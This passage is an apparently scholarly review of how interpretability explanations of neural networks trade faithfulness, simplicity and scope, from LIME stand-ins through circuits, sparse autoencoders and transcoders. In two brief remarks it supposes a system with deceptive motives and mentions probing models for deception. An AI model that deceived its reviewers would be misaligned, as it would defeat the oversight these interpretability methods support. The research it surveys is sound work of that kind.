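Some philosophers think stand-ins can be useful even though they are partly false. Zerilli argues that a brief explanation that reliably predicts a system's behaviour is often enough for a person to judge whether an automated decision was justified. The explanation can leave out most of the system and need not be realistic about how it works. We accept similar explanations from people. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents expect two or three reasons, without needing to know how the councillors' brains produced the decision.

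His best example is a network that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the network relied on snow in the background. Snow is not a property of wolves, so a reader can reject it as a reason for the classification without knowing anything about the network's weights.

Zerilli grants that people need deeper explanations when they want to repair or control a system, or when a short one predicts badly. He also concedes that brevity and prediction can conflict. If 100 features matter equally, a list of ten leaves out 90 per cent of the influence, and a list of all 100 is hard to take in.

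Zerilli is less convincing about explanations that cite the wrong cause. Suppose a model scores prisoners by age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and a stand-in attributes the scores to race. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, as long as it predicts the scores. Yet it would mislead anyone who acted on it, because changing the race on a prisoner's file would not change the score. A stand-in can predict ordinary cases well and still be wrong about what would happen if someone intervened.

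Zerilli's argument also assumes that the system has no deceptive motives, an assumption he thinks is safe for the supervised systems he discusses, such as those that score or classify. A reviewer trying to find out whether a system is deceptive cannot assume this.

Fleisher defends stand-ins by comparing them with idealised models in science. Critics say that stand-ins only rationalise a model's decisions, because they compute something different from the model and sometimes give different outputs. Fleisher replies that the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, also departs from how real gases behave, because it treats their molecules as if they did not attract one another, yet students still learn something true about gases from it.

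He gives three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealization rather than a mistake. It makes the model simpler, marks some factors as unimportant by setting them to an obviously false value such as zero, and draws attention to one causal pattern among many. He finds all three in LIME, which greys out the parts of an image that made little difference. He adds that none of these signs is proof, and that a stand-in must also predict well.

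Physicists know where the ideal gas law fails, but a loan applicant who gets a LIME explanation often has no guide to where it stops holding. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in 25 litres, the gas law agrees to within half a per cent with the van der Waals equation, which allows for attraction between molecules. In half a litre, the gas law gives a pressure about 25 per cent higher than the van der Waals equation does.

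The applicant also can't tell what a zero means. A feature may be missing from a LIME explanation because it made no difference, or because the list had already reached its limit of *K* features. Physicists aren't misled by the zero in the gas law, because they know that molecules attract one another. Fleisher admits that methods often disagree and that some are easy to fool, so well-supported stand-ins may be rare. His argument shows that a false explanation can give understanding, but we need to test where a particular explanation holds to know whether it does.

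### Two kinds of simplicity

Everyone in this debate assumes that some models are simpler than others. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, found that two kinds of model most researchers consider simple are simple in different ways. A linear model is a weighted sum of the inputs, so anyone who knows how it behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. A small decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives one answer for each group. Its answer for one group doesn't help predict its answer for the next, but a reader can quickly see how it divides the cases.

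Whether a linear model or a tree gives the shorter explanation depends on the model being explained. If the output is 2*x* for *x* between 0 and 1, a linear model needs one weight to be exact, while a tree needs 20 groups to come within 0.05. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 at *x* = 0.5, a tree needs only one question to be exact, while any straight line will be off by about 0.5 or more somewhere. LIME's *Ω* can count the weights of a linear model or the depth of a tree, but the formula doesn't specify how many weights are as complex as one level of depth.

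Räz found the same problem within a single method, multivariate adaptive regression splines, which combines features of linear models and trees. Its measure of complexity adds a penalty for the number of variables to a penalty for the number of splits, and no theory determines how much each should count. He identified four things that make a model harder to grasp: more inputs, more parts, more complicated curves and more interactions between variables. Reducing one can increase another, and deep networks are hard to grasp in all four ways.

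Program length also doesn't settle which of two readable explanations is simpler, because the ranking can depend on the programming language. Changing the language changes *K* by at most a fixed constant, which Rao rightly calls negligible for very complex functions. But a readable explanation is short, and the constant may be longer than the explanation.

Räz still treats simplicity as meaningful within a given kind of model, where it is usually clear what makes one example easier to grasp than another. So if making an explanation more faithful seems to make it less simple, the tradeoff may disappear when someone chooses a kind of explanation that suits the network better.

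## Circuits that explain one narrow task, 2020 to 2026

Researchers who want to know how a network produces its outputs, and not just approximate those outputs, have to examine its parts, and many have done so by searching for circuits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this programme to a 2020 article that described neural networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Researchers first studied image networks and later extended the work to language models.

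### How researchers find a circuit

The basic method for finding a circuit is to run the network on a prompt, overwrite the activations of one part and let the rest of the computation continue. If the answer changes a lot, researchers add that part to the circuit and look for the earlier parts that feed it. A part mattered little for the task if overwriting it hardly changes the answer.

Researchers also have to choose what value to replace a part's activity with. Zero is the simplest, but later parts of the network may rely on the part's usual level of activity, so zero can disrupt more than intended. An average over many similar prompts removes what varies between them and keeps what they share. Researchers can also use the value from a related prompt that has a different answer. To test a finished circuit, they replace the activity of everything outside it and check whether the circuit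 can still do the task.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. It has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads do this task.

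Wang and colleagues proposed that the network finds the names, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. Working backwards from the output, they found three heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence. Four more heads steer these away from the repeated name, using input from heads that detect the repetition. When they disabled the three copying heads, performance fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over the copying. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including eight of these backup heads and two that make the right answer less likely.

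The test of faithfulness compares the circuit with the full network on logit difference, the logarithm of the odds of the right name over the wrong one. The full network averages 3.56 (odds of about 35 to 1). The circuit alone averages 3.10 (about 22 to 1), which is 87 per cent of the network's score.

Wang and colleagues added two tests. Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference in some setting, and each one accounted for at least 1 per cent of the original score. Completeness requires the circuit and the network to behave similarly when researchers remove the same heads from both. Suppose a network contains two copies of a mechanism. A circuit with only one copy would be faithful, but if that copy were removed from both, the network would still work and the circuit would not. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or a class at a time.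 But when they searched for the most damaging removals, the gap between circuit and network reached 3.09, almost as large as the original score.

A simpler 13-head circuit, which left out the backups and some other heads, came within 0.1 of the network's score, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness and size would have chosen the smaller circuit, although it did worse on completeness. The count of 26 also understates how much of the network the task needs. Wang and colleagues left the network's other main components, the layers that process each position separately, running as usual. The network can't do the task when all but the first of those layers are disabled.

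### What happened on other prompts

All the prompts came from 15 sentence templates in which only the giver's name appeared twice. Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict that the network would make more errors if the other name was repeated too, and tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." The network then ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. The prediction succeeded, though they granted that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit. The result also exposed a problem with the explanation, because its three steps would discard both names and leave nothing to output, yet the network was still right 77 per cent of the time.

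In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied this case and one in which Mary's name appears three times. They measured the logit difference of the network, the original circuit, and a new circuit they found for each kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Network | Original circuit | New circuit | Connections in new circuit |
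|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | (same as original) | 110 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 | 120 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 130 |

On the last kind of prompt, the original circuit scores more than two and a half times as high as the network it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which overwrites every path outside the circuit. The only path left into the heads that detect repetition starts from the second "John", so the circuit always suppresses John, which is the wrong answer. In the full network, those heads also receive the repeated "Mary" and have to process both names.

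The new circuits use the same 26 heads and all the original connections, plus ten connections for each extra "Mary". Counted by parts, the explanation gained scope with little added complexity. But the three-step description that made the circuit understandable did not carry over, because it gives no way to choose between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues partly explained the choice by a head that mostly attends to whichever name came first, and left the rest for later work.

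### How the score depends on the method

Even on the original prompts, the 87 per cent figure depends on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. They overwrote whole heads or only the connections between heads, with averages or swapped values, at every word or only at the words that the circuit leaves out. Some combinations scored above 100 per cent and others below zero. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which overwrote connections at specific words, gave a median score well over 100 per cent.

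A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated from totals or calculated for each prompt and then averaged. As an invented example, suppose the network scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the network's gives 89 per cent. The percentages for the separate prompts are 75 and 200, which average 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual prompts.

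Part of the disagreement is about scope. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny network that they understood completely because it had been compiled from a written program. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so it seems essential. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so it seems irrelevant. Both results are correct. In the same way, testing with zeros can make the indirect-object circuit include whatever determines that a name should come next, while testing with averages holds that constant. A circuit's scope therefore depends on what the researchers held constant as well as the prompts they used.

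### Simplified models on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested most directly whether simpler explanations have narrower scope. They trained small two-layer networks on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent one that is still open. They tested the networks on familiar patterns of opening and closing, on new patterns, and on deeper nesting than in training. The networks were perfect or nearly perfect on familiar and new patterns, and about 75 per cent accurate on deeper nesting.

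The second attention layer finds the matching bracket by comparing lists of 32 numbers, one for each position. Researchers often compress such lists to the few directions in which they vary most, so that people can plot and inspect them. Friedman and colleagues ran the network with the compressed lists in place of the originals. With only four directions, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100 per cent of familiar patterns. On new patterns, its answers differed considerably from those of the original, which still made almost no mistakes. Even with eight directions, it did badly at nesting depths of 11 and 12 in cases that the original handled correctly. The compression preserved whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but lost much of the information about its exact depth, which the network needed for harder sequences.

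They found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they compressed one attention head at a time from 64 directions to 16, the simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one head, agreement on such names was 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. But they found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because code written by people offers other clues to the correct bracket.

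In the bracket experiment, a much simpler account matched the network almost perfectly on familiar data but failed on new data, so the simplification reduced the account's scope. Tests on familiar patterns alone would not have revealed this. Friedman and colleagues also tried making the attention head attend only to the position it weights most heavily, which is simpler than spreading attention over many positions. This version matched the network on new patterns too, and differed only on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. If the tradeoff were strict, both simplifications would have lost scope.

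In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) give a reason why compression can discard the wrong things. In one of their small networks, two directions were enough to read off an easy feature perfectly, but a harder feature could be read off only at chance with fewer than four. How strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on how common the feature is and how easy it is to compute, so the directions with the most variation may not matter most. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including some unfamiliar examples when choosing the directions might narrow the gap. This requires knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to include.

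### Whether circuits recur

Varied inputs limit a circuit's scope less if the network reuses the same circuit on many of them. The universality hypothesis, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) call it in *Unboxing the Black Box*, is the hopeful view that similar features and circuits appear across tasks and models.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much circuits overlap across examples of the same task. They used five language models and six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they defined the circuit as the 10 per cent of parts that mattered most, then calculated what share of it recurred in at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6 per cent when the parts were whole attention heads and layers, and 3.9 per cent when they were single neurons.

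The coarse circuits recurred, but they were barely specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. A description that fits addition and science questions equally well has wide scope but explains little about either. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but changed from one example to the next. Researchers have thus measured inside a network the conflict between causal detail and generality that Matthewson described for biological models.

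Some of the variety may come from the researchers' methods. Li and Subramani used two automated methods to find circuits and measured the overlap between circuits as the fraction of all parts in either circuit that appear in both. For coarse circuits, the overlap was 0.23 when the two methods were applied to the same task, compared with 0.56 when one of the methods was applied to two different tasks. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did, which makes it hard to tell how varied the network itself is.

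Other results also depend on which components researchers count as part of a circuit. *K-MSHC* (2025) reports that the attention heads Google's Gemma-9B uses for grammar and for arithmetic overlap by about 20 per cent if one includes weaker heads, but hardly at all among the strongest. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), circuits for 200 separate facts in GPT-2 Large shared far more parts than random selections of the same size. After reviewing several such studies, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that "neither reuse nor failure should be presumed" in a new setting. There is less evidence on whether circuits recur across models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names.

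### Changing the network to shrink its circuits

Researchers can also train a network that is easier to explain, rather than look for a better explanation of an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the network fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

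One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer detects a quotation mark and its type, and a later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end. Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability, so a short explanation correctly predicted behaviour outside the prompts it came from, and even in other networks.

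But a search for the smallest circuit can find one that the network does not use. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

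In a second test, each sentence had two names, and the correct pronoun matched the first. Drori ran the search only on sentences that paired a man's name with a woman's, which a circuit can get right by detecting the gender of the second name and outputting the opposite pronoun. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit with the required accuracy, but many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender. The full model gave it 0.81 on average, so it must have used a different method. As in the bracket experiment, some circuits that matched the full model on the inputs used in the search failed to match it on new ones.

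Drori replaced activations with zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. The results are evidence against choosing circuits by size and accuracy alone, but they don't settle whether training sparse networks is a good idea.

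The main drawback of sparse training is that the network can do less with a given amount of computing. Gao and colleagues found that, in a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions, so the frontier moved outwards, which is possible in Levins's diagram. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

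Limiting a model's activity instead of its weights may harm its performance less. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block respond at a time. It predicted text about as well as a dense model with an eighth as many of these neurons. A written description of what a neuron responds to predicted its activity 87 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the dense model and 50 per cent for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues then looked for circuits on 15 prompts. For 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer recovered at least 95 per cent of the probability the model gave its prediction. The median was 12 neurons. Each circuit explains one prediction on one prompt, so it is very simple but has almost no scope.

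*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain a much smaller unit, the single weight, across a much wider scope. It reports that many weights in sparse models have an explanation that holds across all the data, which was not true of dense models. A reader would still need to combine a great many of these explanations to follow one behaviour.

None of this explains a dense model that is already in use. Gao and colleagues began to address this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to output the other kind. A second example, about when a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. They suggest training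 such a sparse partner only on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal, because covering everything a leading model does would take too much compute.

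## Sparse features that stand in for a network, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can train a sparse network from the start, or they can leave a dense one as it is and train a second, more readable network to imitate part of it. They then use this replacement network to explain the original. LIME's stand-ins imitate only a model's answers, but replacement networks imitate its internal activations, so they are meant to be mechanistically faithful as well. The two main kinds are sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

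### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the directions of some features must then overlap, so a reading of one feature also picks up others.

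Suppose a layer has two units but three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the inner products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero recovers the features exactly. But if the first two features are both active with strength 1, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear to have half their real strength. This way of reading features therefore works only when few of them are active at once.

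### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers began applying sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. It takes the activation *x* at one place in the network and turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths,

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*),

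where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions *d*ᵢ of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ.

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*).

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures unfaithfulness. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A researcher chooses *λ*, like the weights in Søgaard's sum. A person or another language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models choose which language to write in, only hundreds of the 10,000 to 100,000 features were active.

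A researcher can train several autoencoders with different values of *λ* and plot each one's error against its average number of active features. The best of them form a frontier. Raising *λ* leaves fewer active features for a reader to consider but increases the error. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe faithfulness and sparsity as two objectives "in tension".

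### How better designs moved the frontier

Part of the tension came from the training formula. Suppose an activation consists of one feature with strength 1, and *λ* = 1. The autoencoder then minimises (1 − *f*)² + *f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1/2. This is half the true strength, although *f* = 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly with the same single feature active. The penalty is on strength rather than the number of active features because that number changes in jumps, and training works by reducing a quantity in small steps.

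The gated autoencoder of April 2024 calculates which features are active separately from how strong they are, and it penalises only the first calculation. In models with up to seven billion parameters, it typically needed about half as many active features as the standard design for comparable faithfulness. People who did not know which design a feature came from rated features from both about equally interpretable.

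*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2024) removed the penalty. Its TopK design keeps the *k* strongest features on each input and sets the rest to zero, so a researcher chooses the number of active features directly. With 32,768 features, TopK had lower error than the standard design at the same sparsity and did about as well as the gated one. JumpReLU followed a month later. It gives each feature its own threshold and ignores activations below it. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU was more faithful than the gated and TopK designs at a given sparsity. *Language Defaults Before Content* still used JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders in November 2026.

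Within four months, researchers had three designs that lowered the error without adding active features. Any limit inferred from the 2023 frontier would therefore have been a limit of the training method.

The best autoencoders looked more faithful on some measures than on others. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations in place of the real ones. The autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on a common measure. But on that measure an autoencoder that wipes out the activations would score zero, and wiping them out does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 2 and rises to 12 when the activations are wiped out. An autoencoder that raises it to 2.18 then scores 98.2 per cent. Gao and colleagues preferred another comparison, in which GPT-4 with the reconstruction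 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power as GPT-4.

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders depends on the total number of features and on *k*. For 16 million features, it gives an error of about 30 per cent with 32 active and 23 per cent with 128 active, where 100 per cent is the error from always guessing the average activation. Extrapolating the formula to unlimited features lowers these errors only to about 20 and 18 per cent. They suggest that some of the remaining error may be unstructured noise or another kind of structure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts*, OpenAI thought that covering all of GPT-4's features would take billions or even trillions of features.

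That remainder could in principle be eliminated. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one feature active at a time, because it could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would be as faithful and as sparse as possible but would explain nothing, since no feature would show what two inputs have in common. The number of active features therefore measures, at most, how simple the explanation is for one input. Anyone using the explanation on many inputs also has to learn what all the other features mean.

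### Better reconstruction and better features

Shi and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder with lower error and greater sparsity has not necessarily found the features the network uses. They cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

Sparsity can distort features. For example, an autoencoder might have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". If the "snake" feature also includes the S direction, the autoencoder can represent "snake" with that feature alone, which saves one active feature. The S feature then has an exception that is missing from its label. Researchers call this absorption.

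Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring the first few features to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. The general features must therefore cover exceptions that specialised features would otherwise handle. On Gemma 2 2B, this cut a measure of absorption for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, while the share of variance explained fell by two percentage points. The features' labels hold on more inputs, but the reconstruction is slightly less faithful.

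Another design minimises the change in the model's output instead of the error in its activations. In one case that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 features for a cluster around one direction that varied a lot but hardly affected the output, while the new design used two. With the same number of active features, the new design raised the model's prediction error less than 45 per cent as much as the ordinary one did. But when researchers trained only on the output, different random starts produced different features and different routes through the later layers, which left the mechanism less certain even though behavioural faithfulness had improved.

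Narrower training data may also help. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, researchers built a reference set of features from what they already knew about the circuit. Autoencoders trained only on prompts for that task came close to the reference, while those trained on general text did worse on every test. This looks like a conflict between faithfulness and scope, but it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from the data because the researchers also tuned the narrow autoencoders more thoroughly.

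### From states to steps

An autoencoder describes the network's state at one place. It can show that a feature for Texas is active, but not how the network got from "Dallas" to Texas. A transcoder imitates a step in the computation. It takes the input to one of the layers that process each word position separately and learns to reproduce that layer's output through sparse features. Its training objective has the same two terms as the autoencoder's, with the layer's output in place of *x*.

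*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. A feature that the network repeats across layers then needs to appear only once. The researchers trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

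| Model | Features in total | Active features per word position | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Larger transcoders did better in both models. In Haiku, they had less error and fewer active features, but they had more features in total and needed more computing.

Ameisen and colleagues then ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder's output in place of the layers it imitated. The modified model's most likely next word matched the original's on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. The share would probably be higher on ordinary text, because they left out trivial cases by including only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Small errors in early layers also feed into later ones and grow. An explanation read directly from the modified model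 would have wide scope but would describe a model that often gives a different answer from the original.

### Exact for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore study a corrected replacement for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one at every layer and word position, and add these differences back as fixed error terms. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from one word to another, and the factors that rescale activations. The replacement then has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt.

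On a different prompt, the error terms and attention patterns would be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and departs from it further away, as the line 2*x* − 1 does with *x*². They gain faithfulness by narrowing the scope to a single prompt, so they have to repeat the procedure for each one.

The match on the prompt is not evidence that the features are right, because even a transcoder that always output zero would match once the error terms were added. Evaluating the features requires checking how much of the computation passes through them and how much comes from the error terms, which have no interpretation and no traceable cause.

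With everything else fixed, the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight, and the total input to a feature is the sum of these influences. Ameisen and colleagues draw these influences as an attribution graph, with features, words, error terms and possible outputs as nodes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they keep only the nodes and connections that most affect the output. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, they report the graph's completeness at four sizes. Completeness is roughly the share of the influence on the graph's nodes that comes from the features and words they kept.

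| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This frontier is for a single prompt, the narrowest possible scope. Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 12 points of completeness, but going from 137 to 236 adds only four. Researchers then merge similar nodes by hand and select the parts they consider interesting. Most readers see these final diagrams, but Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how complete they are.

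Cross-layer transcoders made the graphs simpler. On one analogy prompt, the average path from the words to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that each covered one layer. The paths were shorter partly because the cross-layer transcoders merged a chain of Copenhagen features that activated one another across layers. But features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each other along the way, and the shorter graph leaves this out. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the graph is simpler because it misdescribes the mechanism, even though cross-layer transcoders match the model's outputs better.

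### How often the graphs helped

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct route. To test the path through Texas, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's Texas features and activated its California features. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Texas was a real intermediate step, because the test changed the original model and not just its replacement.

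The graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, by the researchers' own estimate. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. In one failed case, the model refused a disguised request for malicious code. Almost all the nodes for the disguised text were error terms, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. The transcoder's training data contained little text like this. A safety reviewer may care most about such prompts.

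Other failures came from the fixed attention patterns. For a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model had recognised the right option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added a way to explain attention patterns through features. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published replications and extensions of attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of networks.

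Even on a prompt where the replacement is exact, changing a feature can affect it differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer after such a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable about a feature's effects on nearby layers than on distant ones.

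An explanation can cover more than one prompt only if the same features recur across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but there was none. Each feature that promoted "during" covered only some of the contexts, and features seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder might have more general features, but it would capture less of the model's computation. So there is a tradeoff between faithfulness and scope here, at least for this kind of transcoder.

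Addition was easier. For 36 + 59, one set of Haiku's features computed the sum's last digit, 5, another estimated its size, and later features combined the two to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues looked at all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found the same kinds of features and could interpret most of the connections between them. One account could cover so many prompts because they had a lot in common. This agrees with Matthewson's view that tradeoffs depend on how heterogeneous the systems are.

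### What rewording does to the features

A useful explanation should also hold for prompts that mean the same thing. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested existing autoencoders and transcoders for five model families at three levels of rewording, from a single synonym to a full paraphrase. They measured the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after rewording as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either.

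Under full paraphrase, the overlap averaged over layers was 0.13 for GPT-2's autoencoder and 0.54 for its transcoder, or about 5 and 14 shared features out of 20. For Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder scored 0.54 and the transcoder 0.31, so the transcoder was not steadier in general.

These figures describe bad cases, not averages over the paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff took the range of activations that the paraphrases produced and searched it for the point where the features changed most. Some points in that range may not correspond to any real sentence. But a more thorough search might have found a lower overlap, so the figures are upper limits on the worst-case overlap.

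Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word on 21 per cent of the minor rewordings. A faithful explanation should change when the computation changes. Ladner and Althoff illustrate this with a replacement network that always shows the same harmless features, which would be perfectly stable and completely unfaithful. Judging an explanation by its stability therefore requires knowing how stable the model is.

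They therefore also calculated a limit on how far the replacement can depart from the original anywhere in the range. Their method does this without trying every point. For instance, if *x* lies between 1 and 2, then 3*x* − 1 must lie between 2 and 5. They applied the same kind of calculation to the difference between the two networks. In every model they tested, the limit was larger in later layers.

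Next they retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with a penalty on the size of this possible error. The certified limit fell by about 90 per cent. The number of active features fell by 81 per cent, from 74.4 to 13.9, although they had not added a penalty for active features. Sparsity and faithfulness across the range both improved, so the earlier autoencoder was well inside the frontier on these two measures, like the poor model in Levins's diagram. The number of active features doesn't measure whether those that remain still have clear meanings, so the retrained autoencoder may not be easier to understand.

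The improvement came with slightly worse reconstruction on the original sentences. A separate test, which let every activation vary by the same fixed amount, shows where the retraining helped. The figures are the median certified limits on the error.

| Variation allowed in each activation | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| ±0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
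| ±0.1 | 320.4 | 94.6 |

The original has the better guarantee very close to a known input, while the retrained one has the better guarantee over a wider range, so faithfulness and scope still conflicted after the easy gain in simplicity. The retrained version's limits are also still large compared with the variation allowed.

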